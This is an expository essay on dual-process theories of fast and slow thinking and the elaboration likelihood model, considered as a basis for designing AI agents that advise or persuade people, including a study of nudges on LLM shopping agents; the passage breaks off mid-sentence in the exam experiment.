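# Fast and slow thinking as a basis for AI agents that persuade or advise people

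## The basic distinction between fast and slow thinking

Dual-process theories in psychology hold that people think in two ways. One is fast and automatic, as when someone recognises a friend's face. The other is slow and deliberate, as when someone works out a tax bill by hand. Psychologists developed these theories to explain errors in reasoning and, separately, why some messages persuade people and others fail. Designers of artificial agents (software that talks with people, advises them or tries to change their behaviour) now use the theories too, and some propose agents that target one kind of thinking or the other.

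Suppose two chatbots both advise a man with high blood pressure to eat less salt. One adds that a famous actor has given up salt. The other describes the results of a clinical trial: how many people took part, how far blood pressure fell among those who cut down, and what happened to those who did not. Both chatbots may be equally successful at getting him to eat less salt, but probably by prompting different kinds of thinking. A designer has to choose whether an agent should offer a cue that a person can accept at a glance or reasons that take effort to follow. Another question is whether the designer could tell afterwards which kind of thinking the message had prompted.

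### Two problems with tempting answers

Kahneman illustrated the distinction in his Nobel Prize lecture, *Maps of Bounded Rationality* (2002), with a puzzle that the decision researcher Shane Frederick had tried on students. Someone pays $1.10 for a bat and a ball, and the bat is $1 dearer than the ball. The task is to work out the price of the ball.

Most people are tempted to say "10 cents", because $1.10 divides so easily into a dollar and 10 cents. But if the ball costs 10 cents, the bat costs $1.10 and the pair costs $1.20. To get the right answer, call the price of the ball x. The bat then costs x + 1.00, and

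x + (x + 1.00) = 1.10
2x = 0.10
x = 0.05

A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Asked what the ball costs, many people think of 10 cents, but the correct answer is 5 cents. At Princeton, 47 of 93 students got this wrong, as did 164 of 293 at the University of Michigan. Students at these universities can do the algebra, and Kahneman attributes their errors to not checking the answer that came to mind.

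*Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making* (Frederick, 2005) gives several signs that people first think of "10 cents" in the bat-and-ball problem, even when they end up with the correct answer, 5 cents. Respondents had often crossed out 10 cents next to 5 cents in the margins of the answer sheets, but never the other way round. Those who answered 10 cents guessed that 92% of people would solve the problem, while those who answered 5 cents guessed 62%, presumably because they had noticed the trap. People also did far better on a version without a tempting way to split the total, in which a banana and a bagel cost 37 cents together and the banana costs 13 cents more than the bagel. The algebra is the same (the bagel costs 12 cents) and the numbers are, if anything, more awkward.

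The other standard example concerns probability. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, described a fictional woman, Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and social justice, and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. They asked 142 undergraduates whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement, and 85% chose the feminist bank teller.

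That answer breaks a basic law of probability, the conjunction rule:

P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so if 5 out of 100 women who fit Linda's description are bank tellers, at most 5 can be feminist bank tellers. Tversky and Kahneman concluded that the students had judged how closely Linda resembled each description. Adding "feminist" to "bank teller" makes the description fit her better, but it cannot make it more likely to be true.

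They then tried several ways to help people avoid the mistake. The students might have read "bank teller" as "bank teller who is not a feminist", so a new group rated the probability of each statement separately, which removes any reason to read it that way, and 82% still rated the feminist bank teller as more likely. Another 58 students saw an argument for each answer, one from the conjunction rule and one from resemblance, and 65% found the resemblance argument more convincing. When students were asked which statement they would bet on for a $10 prize, the error rate fell to 56%. Even among graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, 36% made the error on the rating-scale version. So inviting people to reflect does not reliably produce a better answer, which is a problem for any design that assumes it does.

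### From two systems to two types

Kahneman's lecture calls fast thinking System 1 and slow thinking System 2. System 1 is automatic, takes little effort, works by association and is hard to control. System 2 takes effort, and people direct it deliberately, one step at a time. Frederick illustrates System 1 with recognising your maths teacher as she walks into the room. He illustrates System 2 with finding the square root of 19,163 to two decimal places without a calculator, a problem for which no number springs to mind. In Kahneman's account, people also use slow thinking to check their quick impressions, but they usually check loosely and so miss errors such as the answer "10 cents" to the bat-and-ball problem.

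Jonathan Evans, in *Dual process theories*, finds versions of the distinction between fast and slow thinking in ancient Greek philosophy and in Freud. In the study of reasoning, it grew out of the work of the British psychologist Peter Wason. In his best-known puzzle, four cards show A, D, 3 and 7, and people must say which cards they need to turn over to test the rule that a card with an A on one side has a 3 on the other. The answer is A and 7, since an A on the back of the 7 would break the rule. About one person in ten answers correctly. Most choose A alone or A and 3, the items the rule mentions. *Reasoning, Biases and Dual Processes* (2016) credits Wason's studies with leading to the first dual-process theory of reasoning, which he and Evans published in 1975. Keith Stanovich introduced the labels System 1 and System 2 in 1999, and he and Richard West used them in an influential paper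 in 2000. Kahneman's book *Thinking, Fast and Slow* brought them to general readers in 2011.

By then Evans and Stanovich had both given up the labels. Evans and Stanovich (2013) explain in *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition* that "two systems" suggests exactly two mechanisms, each perhaps with its own place in the brain. But fast thinking is a mixture that includes emotional reactions, habits, and skills practised until they become automatic, and Evans's *In two minds* (2003) had already described System 1 as a set of subsystems. In a later interview with Social Science Space, *Paper to Advance Debate on Dual-Process Theories Genuinely Advanced Debate* (2024), Evans also rejected the idea of a single System 2.

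Evans and Stanovich therefore speak of Type 1 and Type 2 processing, which they define by only a few features. Type 2 processing needs working memory, the mental workspace for holding and manipulating information for a few seconds. It also lets people reason about a supposition without confusing it with what they believe. Type 1 processing uses almost no working memory and runs automatically once triggered. The other features usually listed (fast or slow, unconscious or conscious, biased or correct) typically accompany one type or the other but don't define it. Some critics doubt that even this narrower distinction marks two different kinds of process.

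Both fast and slow thinking can produce right or wrong answers. Stanovich told Social Science Space that people can practise a sound rule until they apply it automatically and it immediately overrides the wrong answer. Thompson (2018) found something similar in people with high cognitive capacity. Statistical information interfered when they tried to judge by belief, which suggests that they found probabilities more intuitive than beliefs. People can also use slow thinking to look for support for what they already believe, so whether an answer is correct does not show whether the person thought fast or slowly.

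How well quick thinking serves people depends a good deal on their environment. Evans and Stanovich call an environment benign when it offers familiar, useful cues and nobody exploits people's reliance on them. It becomes hostile when others, such as advertisers, work out which cues trigger Type 1 processing and arrange them for their own advantage. The chatbot with the famous actor uses such a cue, though its advice may be good.

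### Shortcuts, nudges and measures of reflection

A heuristic is a mental shortcut that gives a quick answer from little information, such as judging Linda's job by resemblance or trusting whatever a famous person does. Tversky and Kahneman's definition covers shortcuts people use on purpose as well as those they use without meaning to, so a heuristic is not always a sign of Type 1 processing. For example, a patient may think carefully about what she can judge for herself and then decide to follow her doctor.

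Anchoring is the tendency of the first answer or number a person sees to pull their later judgments toward it. Someone who reads an adviser's estimate of a house price before making her own will tend to choose a figure close to the adviser's. Tversky and Kahneman note that this pull is often neither deliberate nor conscious. A nudge is a change in how options are presented that shifts choices without removing any option. A canteen nudges its customers when it moves the fruit to the front of the counter and leaves the cake on sale at the back. A nudge can work through either type of processing, so a warning label that makes people stop and think is also a nudge.

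People also differ in how readily they reflect. Frederick built the bat-and-ball problem into the Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT), a set of short problems for which the first answer that comes to mind is usually wrong. The original test has two other problems. If 5 machines take 5 minutes to make 5 widgets, how long do 100 machines take to make 100? The answer is 5 minutes, because each machine makes one widget in that time, though 100 is tempting. If a patch of lily pads doubles in size every day and covers a lake on day 48, when did it cover half the lake? The answer is day 47, though 24 comes to mind. Frederick gave the test to 3,428 people, most of them American undergraduates. A third got nothing right and 17% got all three right. Average scores ranged from 0.57 at the University of Toledo to 2.18 at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The problems take some arithmetic, so a low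 score can reflect weak number skills as well as an unchecked first answer.

Need for cognition is how much a person seeks out and enjoys effortful thinking. Researchers measure it by questionnaire, while the CRT tests performance, which *The Cognitive Reflection Test as a predictor of performance on heuristics-and-biases tasks* counts as one of its strengths. Evans and Stanovich take need for cognition to reflect how much effort people put into Type 2 processing. A low score does not mean that someone uses only Type 1 processing, so an agent that used the questionnaire to sort users into "fast thinkers" and "slow thinkers" would misread the scale.

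### Three claims that designers rely on

An AI agent designed to engage either fast or slow thinking depends on three separate claims. The existence claim is that there are two kinds of processing. The selection claim is that a message or interface can engage one kind rather than the other. The effect claim is that engaging one kind rather than the other changes what people believe or decide. These claims are easy to confuse, but evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

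Much of the support for the claim that fast and slow thinking both exist comes from experiments that hamper slow thinking. Some test whether people accept invalid arguments, such as "Nothing addictive is cheap, and some cigarettes are cheap, so there must be addictive things other than cigarettes." The conclusion is true, but it does not follow from the premises. In experiments that Evans and Stanovich describe, people accepted 71% of invalid arguments with believable conclusions and only 10% of those with unbelievable ones. When researchers put people under time pressure, or made them hold something in memory while they reasoned, this belief bias grew and logical accuracy fell. If the extra burden had simply made the task harder, one would expect more guessing, but people relied more on belief instead.

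The effect claim can fail even when selection succeeds. The man with high blood pressure may read the trial results carefully, decide that the trial was too short to show much, and keep salting his food. The effect claim can also look true when selection has failed. He may glance at the numbers, think "that looks scientific", and stop salting his food.

Testing the selection claim therefore requires process evidence, which shows how a person thought rather than what they concluded. Researchers can gather it by distracting people. Kahneman notes that people can do some tasks while keeping several digits in mind, but that their performance on effortful tasks collapses. A researcher could ask half of each chatbot's users to remember a string of digits as they read. This should weaken the effect of the trial results if they persuade through careful reading, but should weaken the effect of the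 actor's example only slightly if it works as a quick cue.

A better test is probably whether readers respond to the quality of the argument. The researcher could write two versions of the scientific message, one reporting a large, well-run trial and the other a tiny trial with no comparison group. Readers who weigh the evidence should find the large trial more persuasive. If both versions persuade equally, readers are probably treating the numbers as a cue, much as they treat the actor.

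Response times are a limited guide to which type of thinking a person used. Evans and Stanovich cite an experiment in which people who got the Linda problem wrong answered faster than those who got it right. But they list inferring Type 1 (intuitive) thinking from speed among the common fallacies, since people can apply an explicit rule quickly and carelessly. Response times also include reading time, and a page of trial results takes longer to read than a sentence about an actor.

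Some laboratory evidence supports the selection claim. In Evans's 2003 review, strong instructions to reason logically reduced belief bias but did not remove it. Evans and Stanovich add that people of higher cognitive ability suppressed the bias only when specifically told to reason logically. However, a chatbot's choice of example is much subtler than these explicit instructions, so a designer would have to show that it works too.

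Asking users whether they thought a decision over gives the weakest evidence that they did. People who pick the wrong cards in Wason's puzzle defend their choice by appealing to the logic of the task. Evans and Stanovich knew of no case in which a participant gave an established bias, such as belief bias, as the reason for a wrong answer.

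## Competing theories of the two kinds of thinking

Researchers who agree that people think both fast and slowly disagree about how the two kinds of thinking interact. Some hold that slow thinking starts only after fast thinking has produced an answer. Others hold that both start at once, and some critics think that a single process accounts for both. The dispute matters to anyone building an agent because the theories differ on what would make a person stop and think.

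A puzzle in *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking* (De Neys, 2023) helps compare the theories. A person chooses one of two trays and wins a prize by drawing a red marble from it. The small tray holds 10 marbles, one of them red, and the large tray holds 100, nine of them red. The small tray gives a 10% chance of winning and the large one only 9%, yet people often prefer the large tray because it has more red marbles.

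### One after the other, or both at once

The most influential account is the default-interventionist one, which Evans, Stanovich and Kahneman all hold in some form. On this account, a person looking at the trays goes through these steps:

1. Fast thinking produces an answer, "the large tray", from the number of red marbles.
2. Slow thinking checks that answer, usually without much effort.
3. If nothing seems wrong, the person gives the fast answer.
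4. If something does seem wrong, and the person has the time, ability and motivation, slow thinking works out the proportions and replaces the answer with "the small tray".

The testable part is the order of events. When the tempting answer is wrong, people who reach the correct answer should usually have thought of the tempting one first.

Seymour Epstein (1994) and Steven Sloman (1996) proposed instead that both kinds of thinking start as soon as the person sees the trays. Fast thinking responds to the nine red marbles while slow thinking compares 1/10 with 9/100. The person answers without conflict if the two results agree, but otherwise feels drawn to both answers until one prevails. That would explain why someone who knows the conjunction rule can still feel that Linda must be a feminist bank teller.

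De Neys argues that neither account explains how people know when to deliberate. On the default-interventionist account, a person has to notice that "the large tray" conflicts with the proportions. But to notice this she must already have worked out the proportions, which is the job that slow thinking was supposed to begin afterwards. Some theorists reply that a light, low-effort check comes first. De Neys answers that if a light check can find the right answer, nobody needs the hard thinking, and if it can't, it has nothing to compare the fast answer with. Adding a third system to compare the answers doesn't help either, since it would have to wait for the slow answer too. (That third system would be part of the person, unlike the AI that Shaw and Nave's Tri-System Theory counts as a third system.)

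The parallel account doesn't have to explain what triggers slow thinking, but slow thinking would have to run constantly, even when someone adds 2 and 2. Fast thinking would also lose its main advantage, speed, because nobody could tell whether the fast answer was safe until the slow one arrived.

De Neys's argument against the light check is weaker than it looks, because checking an answer is often much easier than finding the right one. In the bat-and-ball problem, adding up the two prices shows that "10 cents" is wrong without giving the right answer. But something has to prompt the person to do the addition, and the default-interventionist account does little to explain what.

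### Willing to think and able to think

Stanovich divides slow thinking into two parts, called the reflective mind and the algorithmic mind. The reflective mind covers a person's goals and thinking habits, such as a readiness to doubt a first impression. The algorithmic mind is the capacity to hold one answer back while working out another.

In the tray problem, fast thinking again suggests the large tray. The reflective mind determines whether the person questions that answer. If she does, the algorithmic mind has to suppress it while she compares the fractions, and only then can she replace it. She can therefore fail because she never thinks of comparing fractions, even if she is good at them, or because she suspects a trick but cannot do the sum.

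Intelligence tests mostly measure the algorithmic side, while questionnaires on need for cognition measure something closer to the reflective side. The Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT) draws on both. An agent that asks "Are you sure?" can help only people who could do the sum but hadn't thought to, and it would have to show the working to those who can't do it.

### Asking people for two answers

Until recently there was little direct evidence on whether people who get these problems right first think of the wrong answer. Earlier studies had found that correct answers take longer and become rarer under time pressure. But that would also happen if some people went straight to slow thinking and never considered the wrong answer. Frederick's crossed-out "10 cents" is better evidence that people correct a wrong first answer, though he didn't report how often he saw it.

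Bago and De Neys (2017), in *Fast logic?*, therefore asked people to give the first answer that came to mind, then answer the same problem again after as much thought as they liked. In one kind of problem, a person picked at random from a study of 995 engineers and 5 boxers is described as "strong". The stereotype suggests a boxer, but the numbers make an engineer far more likely. In the other kind, people judged whether a conclusion follows logically, as in "All flowers need water. Roses need water. Roses are flowers." The conclusion is true but doesn't follow. Half the problems were controls in which the tempting answer was also correct.

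Bago and De Neys had to make sure that people's first answers were intuitive. They ran four online experiments with 419 participants in total. In the first, they simply asked for a quick response. In the second, they allowed three seconds, because a separate group had needed almost that long just to read the question and click on something (2.9 seconds for the stereotype problems and 2.6 for the logic problems). In the third, people had to remember a pattern of four dots, which takes up working memory, while they gave their first answer. The fourth combined the deadline with the dots, and people had to remember the dots until they had given their final answer.

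Averaged over the four experiments, the answers to the problems with a tempting wrong answer came out like this:

| First answer, then final answer | Stereotype problems | Logic problems |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, then wrong | 56.7% | 48.1% |
| Wrong, then right | 10.1% | 6.0% |
| Right, then right | 30.0% | 42.3% |
| Right, then wrong | 3.2% | 3.6% |

The default-interventionist account predicts the first two rows, and the first fits it well, since most people whose first answer was wrong were still wrong at the end. The third row is a problem for the account because people who ended up with the right answer had usually given it at the start, in 74.8% of cases on the stereotype problems and 87.6% on the logic problems. Only a minority of right answers came from correcting a wrong one.

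Luck probably explains some of the right first answers to the logic problems, but little of the result for the stereotype problems. A blind guess between two options is right half the time, but on the control problems, first answers were wrong only about 8% of the time for stereotypes and 23% for logic. If everyone had followed the tempting answer on the harder problems and made careless slips at those rates, about 8% and 23% of first answers would have been right by accident. The actual figures were 33% and 46%. Individuals were also fairly consistent from one problem to the next, which guessing would not produce.

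Defenders of the older view can still argue that people briefly thought slowly within the three seconds. De Neys concedes that no experiment can rule this out, because dual-process theory doesn't specify the point at which thinking becomes deliberate. However, neither the deadline nor the dot task made correct first answers less common, and they were slightly more common with the dot task. Earlier researchers had used the same kinds of pressure to argue for the older view, so it would be odd to reject the method now.

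In seven studies of the bat-and-ball problem, Bago and De Neys (2019) similarly found in *The Smart System 1* that many people who solved it after reflection had already solved it under time pressure and memory load. They suggest that these people use slow thinking to check a correct first answer. In *The smart intuitor*, Raoelison, Thompson and De Neys found that cognitive capacity correlated more strongly with giving the right answer straight away (0.44) than with correcting a wrong one (0.22).

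The experiments undermine the idea that good answers to these problems normally come from slow thinking overruling fast thinking. They do not show that Type 2 processing does not exist. A default-interventionist can accept quick, correct answers from people who have practised a rule until it is automatic.

The figures also give designers reason to doubt that slowing people down will help much. Extra time turned some wrong answers into right ones and some right answers into wrong ones, for a net gain of about 7 percentage points on the stereotype problems and 2 on the logic problems. The gain might be larger if people had good advice to think about. The wider literature is only slightly more encouraging. De Neys cites a large study by Lawson, Larrick and Soll (2020) in which restricting deliberation on a range of classic problems cut accuracy from 62% to 52%.

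### When first ideas compete

If right answers can come to mind quickly, a person may have two quick answers at once, and the clash between them could be what starts slow thinking. Gordon Pennycook, Jonathan Fugelsang and Derek Koehler (2015) built this idea into a three-stage model:

1. The problem brings several quick answers to mind, some sooner and more easily than others.
2. The person either notices that they conflict or doesn't. If she doesn't, she gives the answer that came first.
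3. If she does notice, she thinks harder. She may set her first answer aside and work on another, or she may look for reasons why the first was right all along.

The final stage matters for persuasion because an agent can make someone think hard and leave her more convinced of a mistake. De Neys also reviews evidence on noticing. In most of the studies he cites, people who gave the tempting wrong answer were slower and less confident than on control problems, though a few studies did not find this. This suggests that people often sense that something is wrong but give the answer anyway.

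De Neys's own model adds a rule for when slow thinking starts. Each quick answer has a strength between 0 and 1, which depends largely on how much practice the person has had with it. If I₁ and I₂ are the strengths of two competing answers, the person's uncertainty is

U = 1 − |I₁ − I₂|

Slow thinking starts when U rises above a threshold, d, and stops when U falls back below it. Suppose d is 0.7 (a number chosen only for illustration). Someone looking at the trays has a strong pull toward the large tray, 0.8, and a faint sense that proportions matter, 0.3. Then U = 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and she picks the large tray, feeling slightly uneasy. A person with more practice at fractions might have strengths of 0.8 and 0.7. Now U = 0.9, so he stops to think. If thinking reduces the pull of the large tray to 0.3, U drops to 0.6 and he settles on the small tray. A third person, a statistician, may have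 strengths of 0.2 and 0.9, which give U = 0.3, so she answers correctly without deliberating.

This rule avoids the circularity, since comparing two quick answers takes no slow thinking. It also accounts for the right first answers in the experiments. But nobody observes the strengths or the threshold directly. Unless researchers can measure them separately from the deliberation they are meant to explain, the rule can fit almost any result after the fact. It also has no term for an instruction such as "think carefully", so one would have to assume that the instruction lowers d.

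Other psychologists think De Neys overlooked a better-tested explanation. *We know what stops you from thinking forever* (Ackerman and Morsanyi, 2023) argues that he left out established research on metacognition (how people monitor and control their own thinking), including the role of confidence in deciding whether to think again. *Not feeling right about uncertainty monitoring* (Newman and Thompson, 2023) also objects to his account of what triggers deliberation. Data from Bago and De Neys give this objection some support, because people were noticeably less confident in the first answers they later changed. An agent can ask people how confident they are, but not how strong their intuitions are.

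### Whether there are two kinds at all

The critics discussed so far accept the basic distinction, but others think it groups together features that don't have to occur together. Evans (2008) reviewed the field and found that theorists' lists of features, such as speed and effort, were remarkably consistent. But agreement among theorists doesn't show that the features occur together in people's thinking. Gideon Keren and Yaacov Schul (2009), and later David Melnikoff and John Bargh (2018), argued that the features often occur separately.

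The features used to distinguish the two kinds of thinking don't always occur together. An experienced driver changes gear on purpose but with no effort and hardly any awareness. Someone who lies awake worrying about money is thinking consciously and with effort, but she didn't choose to start and can't easily stop. Six such features, each either present or absent, can combine in 64 ways. A theory of two systems implies that most thinking falls into just two of these combinations, which nobody has shown.

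Arie Kruglanski and Gerd Gigerenzer (2011) proposed that intuitive and deliberate judgments rest on the same kind of rule. A shopper may buy a brand because she recognises it, without noticing that this is why. She may also decide, after some thought, that the familiar brand is the safer choice. She uses the same rule in both cases. On this view, fast and slow thinking are two ends of a scale, and they differ in how easily a rule comes to mind and how much effort a person puts into selecting and applying it.

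In 2013, Evans and Stanovich replied to five criticisms of dual-process theories: that definitions are vague, that the features don't cluster, that thinking varies along a continuum, that one process could explain the data, and that the evidence is unconvincing. Their main complaint was that critics attack a generic dual-process theory that few people hold. They conceded that some of the criticisms apply to some theories. They also conceded most of the point about clustering, since their own definition leaves out most of those features. An action with mixed features, such as a gear change that is effortless but intentional, therefore doesn't contradict that definition.

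Evans and Stanovich answered the objection that thinking varies along a continuum by distinguishing types from modes. People apply Type 2 processing with varying degrees of care, but it doesn't follow that Type 1 processing is a very careless form of Type 2. This is a fair point, but it makes the theory harder to test, because a smooth gradation in behaviour no longer counts against it. The commentary *Only One?* (2013) objected that the model Evans and Stanovich ended up defending looked much like the single-process model they were arguing against.

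A recent experiment tested the single-process idea more exactly. In Forst and Glöckner (2026), *Intuitive and deliberate decisions can be accounted for by the same cognitive process model*, 128 people made 60 choices between two stocks. For each choice they saw whether four experts expected each stock to do well, and how often each expert had been right before. The researchers told one group to decide intuitively and as quickly as possible, and the other to take their time and reflect. The reflective group took 9.2 seconds per choice instead of 5.6, and made the statistically best choice 91% of the time instead of 87%.

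If reflection brings in a different process, the slower group should have relied more on step-by-step rules, such as following the most accurate expert or adding up the experts' opinions. Forst and Glöckner compared several such rules with a network model in which the evidence and the options influence each other. A favourable forecast raises support for a stock, and a stock that is gaining support strengthens the forecasts that favour it, until the network stabilises. The network model best described 59% of participants, and the mix of strategies didn't differ significantly between the two groups. People also decided faster when the forecasts clearly favoured one stock. Because the number of forecasts never changed, someone adding them up one by one should have taken about as long every time.

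The result is strong evidence that slow thinking need not proceed step by step. It is weaker evidence on whether all thinking is of one kind. The difference between groups was not significant, but a comparison of 67 people with 61 could miss a modest real difference, and the task had no tempting wrong answer that slow thinking would need to correct. Forst and Glöckner say that their results do not rule out distinct processes in Stanovich's algorithmic mind. Their participants may not have needed those processes for this task.

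### How one process can look like two

In another family of single-process models, people gather evidence until they have enough to answer. Simple arithmetic shows how such a process could produce both quick mistakes and slow corrections.

Suppose someone working on the bat-and-ball problem keeps a running total of the evidence. Evidence for "10 cents" raises the total, and evidence for "5 cents" lowers it. She answers "10 cents" if the total climbs to some limit, and "5 cents" if it falls equally far below zero. Because $1.10 splits neatly into $1 and 10 cents, the total rises by 3 in each of the first two steps. She then starts to see that these prices don't fit the problem, and the total falls by 2 in each later step.

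| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New evidence | +3 | +3 | −2 | −2 | −2 | −2 | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| Running total | 3 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 | −6 | −8 |

With a limit of 5, she answers "10 cents" at step 2, which is a fast error. With a limit of 8, the total peaks at 6, then falls to −8 at step 9, and she answers "5 cents". The only difference is how much evidence she needs before answering, though an observer might think a second system had overruled the first. If an experimenter had demanded an answer at step 2, she would have said "10 cents" and corrected it later. The model can also produce a correct first answer. If someone is so used to algebra that the evidence runs at −3 per step from the start, the total reaches −6 at step 2, and a limit of 5 gives a fast "5 cents".

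A defender of two types will ask where the −2s come from. If seeing that the prices don't add up takes working memory, then Type 2 processing is still supplying evidence, and the running total only combines the results. The example shows that the timing of answers can't settle whether there are two types of thinking or one process. A better test would be to occupy people's working memory. There is a case for two types if that weakens only the late evidence, but one process looks more likely if it weakens early and late evidence alike.

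It is also unclear whether reflection consists only of a higher limit. Forst and Glöckner note that a change of limit usually comes with changes in confidence and in how people combine evidence, but they found neither. These models are still useful because they let researchers estimate an intuitive leaning instead of inferring it from speed. *Intuition in decision making* used one to study risky choices and found that people with high CRT scores performed better and relied more on intuition. Designers may therefore be wrong to treat a high score as the mark of a slow thinker.

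### Software that behaves as if it had two systems

One striking reason not to infer two systems of thinking from behaviour comes from an experiment on AI agents. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, 2026) tested 3,600 AI shopping agents in a simulated online grocery. Each agent ran on one of six language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and chose between two products in each of six categories, such as milk and pasta. The researchers switched off the model's step-by-step reasoning for half the agents and set it to high for the other half.

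Some agents found one product already selected, a nudge that in people is supposed to work through Type 1 processing. Others saw a notice that one product had the highest customer satisfaction in its category, which the researchers classed as a nudge for Type 2 processing because a shopper has to take the information in. They predicted that more reasoning would weaken the effect of preselection and strengthen the effect of the notice. It did both:

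| Condition | Chose the nudged product, reasoning off | Chose the nudged product, reasoning high |
|---|---|---|
| No nudge | 50% | 49% |
| Preselected product | 92% | 86% |
| Customer satisfaction notice | 96% | 98% |

High reasoning makes a model generate more intermediate text before it acts; it doesn't add a second mind with its own working memory. Halimeh and colleagues say they don't claim that the agents have two cognitive systems. Many readers would take the agents' results as support for two kinds of thinking if they came from a human experiment. But the people in the original experiment fitted the prediction less well than the agents did, since need for cognition made only a weak and inconsistent difference to how they responded to the nudges.

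The effects also differed widely between models. Reasoning weakened the effect of preselection mainly in larger models. With Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, the share of preselected products that agents kept fell from 84% to 48%, which is no better than chance. Reasoning strengthened the effect of the notice mainly in smaller models, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, where it rose from 91% to 99%. The overall average therefore combines effects that mostly came from different models, and psychologists who average over people risk doing the same.

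It is also debatable whether the notice calls for reflection. A shopper can accept "highest customer satisfaction" at a glance, much as the man with high blood pressure might accept the actor's example. An agent with no other instructions about which milk to buy has quite a good reason to follow the ratings, so following them need not be a bias.

The labels are used even less consistently for AI systems. Halimeh and colleagues suggest that language models may behave like System 1 because they generate text by predicting the next word or part of a word. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, calls them System 2 machines because this same piece-by-piece process is slow compared with a program that returns a decision in one pass. A developer who describes an agent as "System 2" may mean either how the software computes or how its users are supposed to think.

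### What each theory tells a designer to do

The theories agree on some practical points, such as giving people time, but they differ on what to do with it.

| Theory | What starts slow thinking | Advice for a designer |
|---|---|---|
| Default-interventionist | A check finds something wrong with the fast answer | Interrupt before people act on their first answer, and give them a simple way to check it |
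| Parallel systems | It starts together with fast thinking | Leave enough time for the slow answer to arrive before asking for a decision |
| Stanovich's reflective and algorithmic minds | The person is inclined to question the fast answer | Find out what is missing: prompt doubt in people who could do the working, and show it to those who couldn't |
| Three-stage model | The person notices that two quick answers conflict | Point out the conflict, then ask for reasons against the first answer so that people don't just defend it |
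| Competing intuitions | Two quick answers have nearly equal strength | Strengthen the better answer through practice or a clearer format, such as "10%" and "9%" for the trays |
| One kind of rule | Nothing separate; effort varies by degrees | Teach a sound rule and make it easy to apply |
| Network that settles | Nothing separate; conflicting evidence takes longer to settle | Show the relevant evidence together, and expect slower decisions when it conflicts |
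| Evidence gathered to a limit | Nothing separate; a higher limit means a longer search | Give people a reason to want more evidence, and put the strongest evidence early |

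## The two routes to persuasion in social psychology

The bat-and-ball problem has a right answer, so researchers can learn how people think from the mistakes they make. Persuasion usually concerns questions without an agreed answer, such as whether a university should introduce a new exam, so social psychologists instead look at whether people respond to the quality of the arguments.

The best-known theory researchers have tested this way is the elaboration likelihood model (ELM), which Petty and Cacioppo (1986) set out in *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion*. They wanted to explain decades of conflicting results. In some experiments, messages persuaded people more when they came from an expert. In others the expert made no difference, and in a few the expert persuaded people less. Petty and Cacioppo proposed that a source's influence depends on how closely people examine what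 the source says.

### How the elaboration likelihood model works

"Elaboration" means thinking about the arguments in a message and relating them to what one already knows. The man with high blood pressure elaborates when he reads the trial results and wonders whether they apply to someone who already takes medication. Petty and Cacioppo trace what happens to a message in steps:

1. The person is either motivated to think about the message or not. She is more motivated if the subject affects her, if she feels responsible for the decision, or if she has a high need for cognition.
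2. She is either able to think about it or not. Distraction and obscure wording make this harder, while background knowledge makes it easier.
3. If she is both motivated and able, she examines the arguments. Her own thoughts in response may be mostly favourable, mostly unfavourable or neither.
4. If she remembers these thoughts and they change how she sees the subject, her attitude moves in the same direction. Unfavourable thoughts can therefore leave her more opposed than before.

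This is the central route. If the process stalls at any step, a simple cue such as an attractive speaker may still change her attitude through the peripheral route. Without a cue, she keeps the attitude she had. Petty and Cacioppo treat the two routes as the ends of a scale, from no thought about the arguments to a thorough examination of every one.

The second step is important for agents that explain technical subjects. Wood, Kallgren and Priesler (1985), in *Access to attitude relevant information in memory as a determinant of persuasion*, found that people who could recall relevant knowledge apparently used it to criticise a message they disagreed with, and hardly changed their opinions. People with little such knowledge seemed to rely more on outside cues and were more likely to be persuaded. So the users who most need an explanation may also be the least able to judge it.

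Careful thought can also be one-sided. Petty and Cacioppo contrast a couple comparing mortgages, who want the best loan from any bank, with parents considering whether their children are delinquents, who may think just as hard but badly want one answer to be true.

According to Petty and Cacioppo, attitudes that people form by the central route last longer, resist counterarguments better and predict behaviour better. Someone who weighs several arguments repeatedly draws on what she already knows, which connects her new attitude to that knowledge. She may also trust the attitude more because she remembers working it out. Accepting a cue may take only a moment and leave a person with no reasoning to support the attitude later. The comparison assumes that two people heard the same message and changed their minds by the same amount. An attitude based on a cue can also last if people meet the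 cue often enough.

The central route is harder for the persuader, who needs an attentive audience and strong arguments. Petty and Cacioppo therefore expect people with a weak case to prefer cues. They add that someone who buys a product or votes for a candidate because of a cue may later become more interested in the arguments.

### The exam experiment

In *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*, Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981) tested whether personal relevance decides which route people take. They played 145 University of Missouri students a recorded argument that final-year students should have to pass a comprehensive exam in their main subject to graduate. The students believed they were rating the recording's sound quality for a campus radio station.

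Half the students read that the university might introduce the exam the following year, which would affect them. The other half read that any change was ten years away. Half the students also learned that the recording was based on a report by the Carnegie Commission on Higher Education, led by a Princeton professor, while the rest learned that a class at a local high school had written the report.

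Finally, half the participants heard strong arguments and half heard weak ones. The strong version relied on data, such as evidence that similar exams had reversed a fall in test scores at other universities. The weak version relied on opinions and anecdotes, such as one about a friend of the author's who had taken such an exam and now had a prestigious academic job. Both versions were the same length and contained eight arguments. Earlier tests had shown that the strong arguments mostly prompted favourable thoughts and the weak ones mostly prompted objections, so "strong" here means convincing to people who think about the arguments, not necessarily sound.

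In the standardised scores below, a higher number means a more favourable attitude to the exam. A separate group of 18 students who heard no recording scored −0.18.

| Source and arguments | Exam next year | Exam in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Carnegie Commission, strong | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| Carnegie Commission, weak | −0.38 | 0.25 |
| High school class, strong | 0.61 | −0.12 |
| High school class, weak | −0.58 | −0.64 |

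To find the effect of the arguments when the exam was a year away, take the average score for strong arguments and subtract the average for weak ones:

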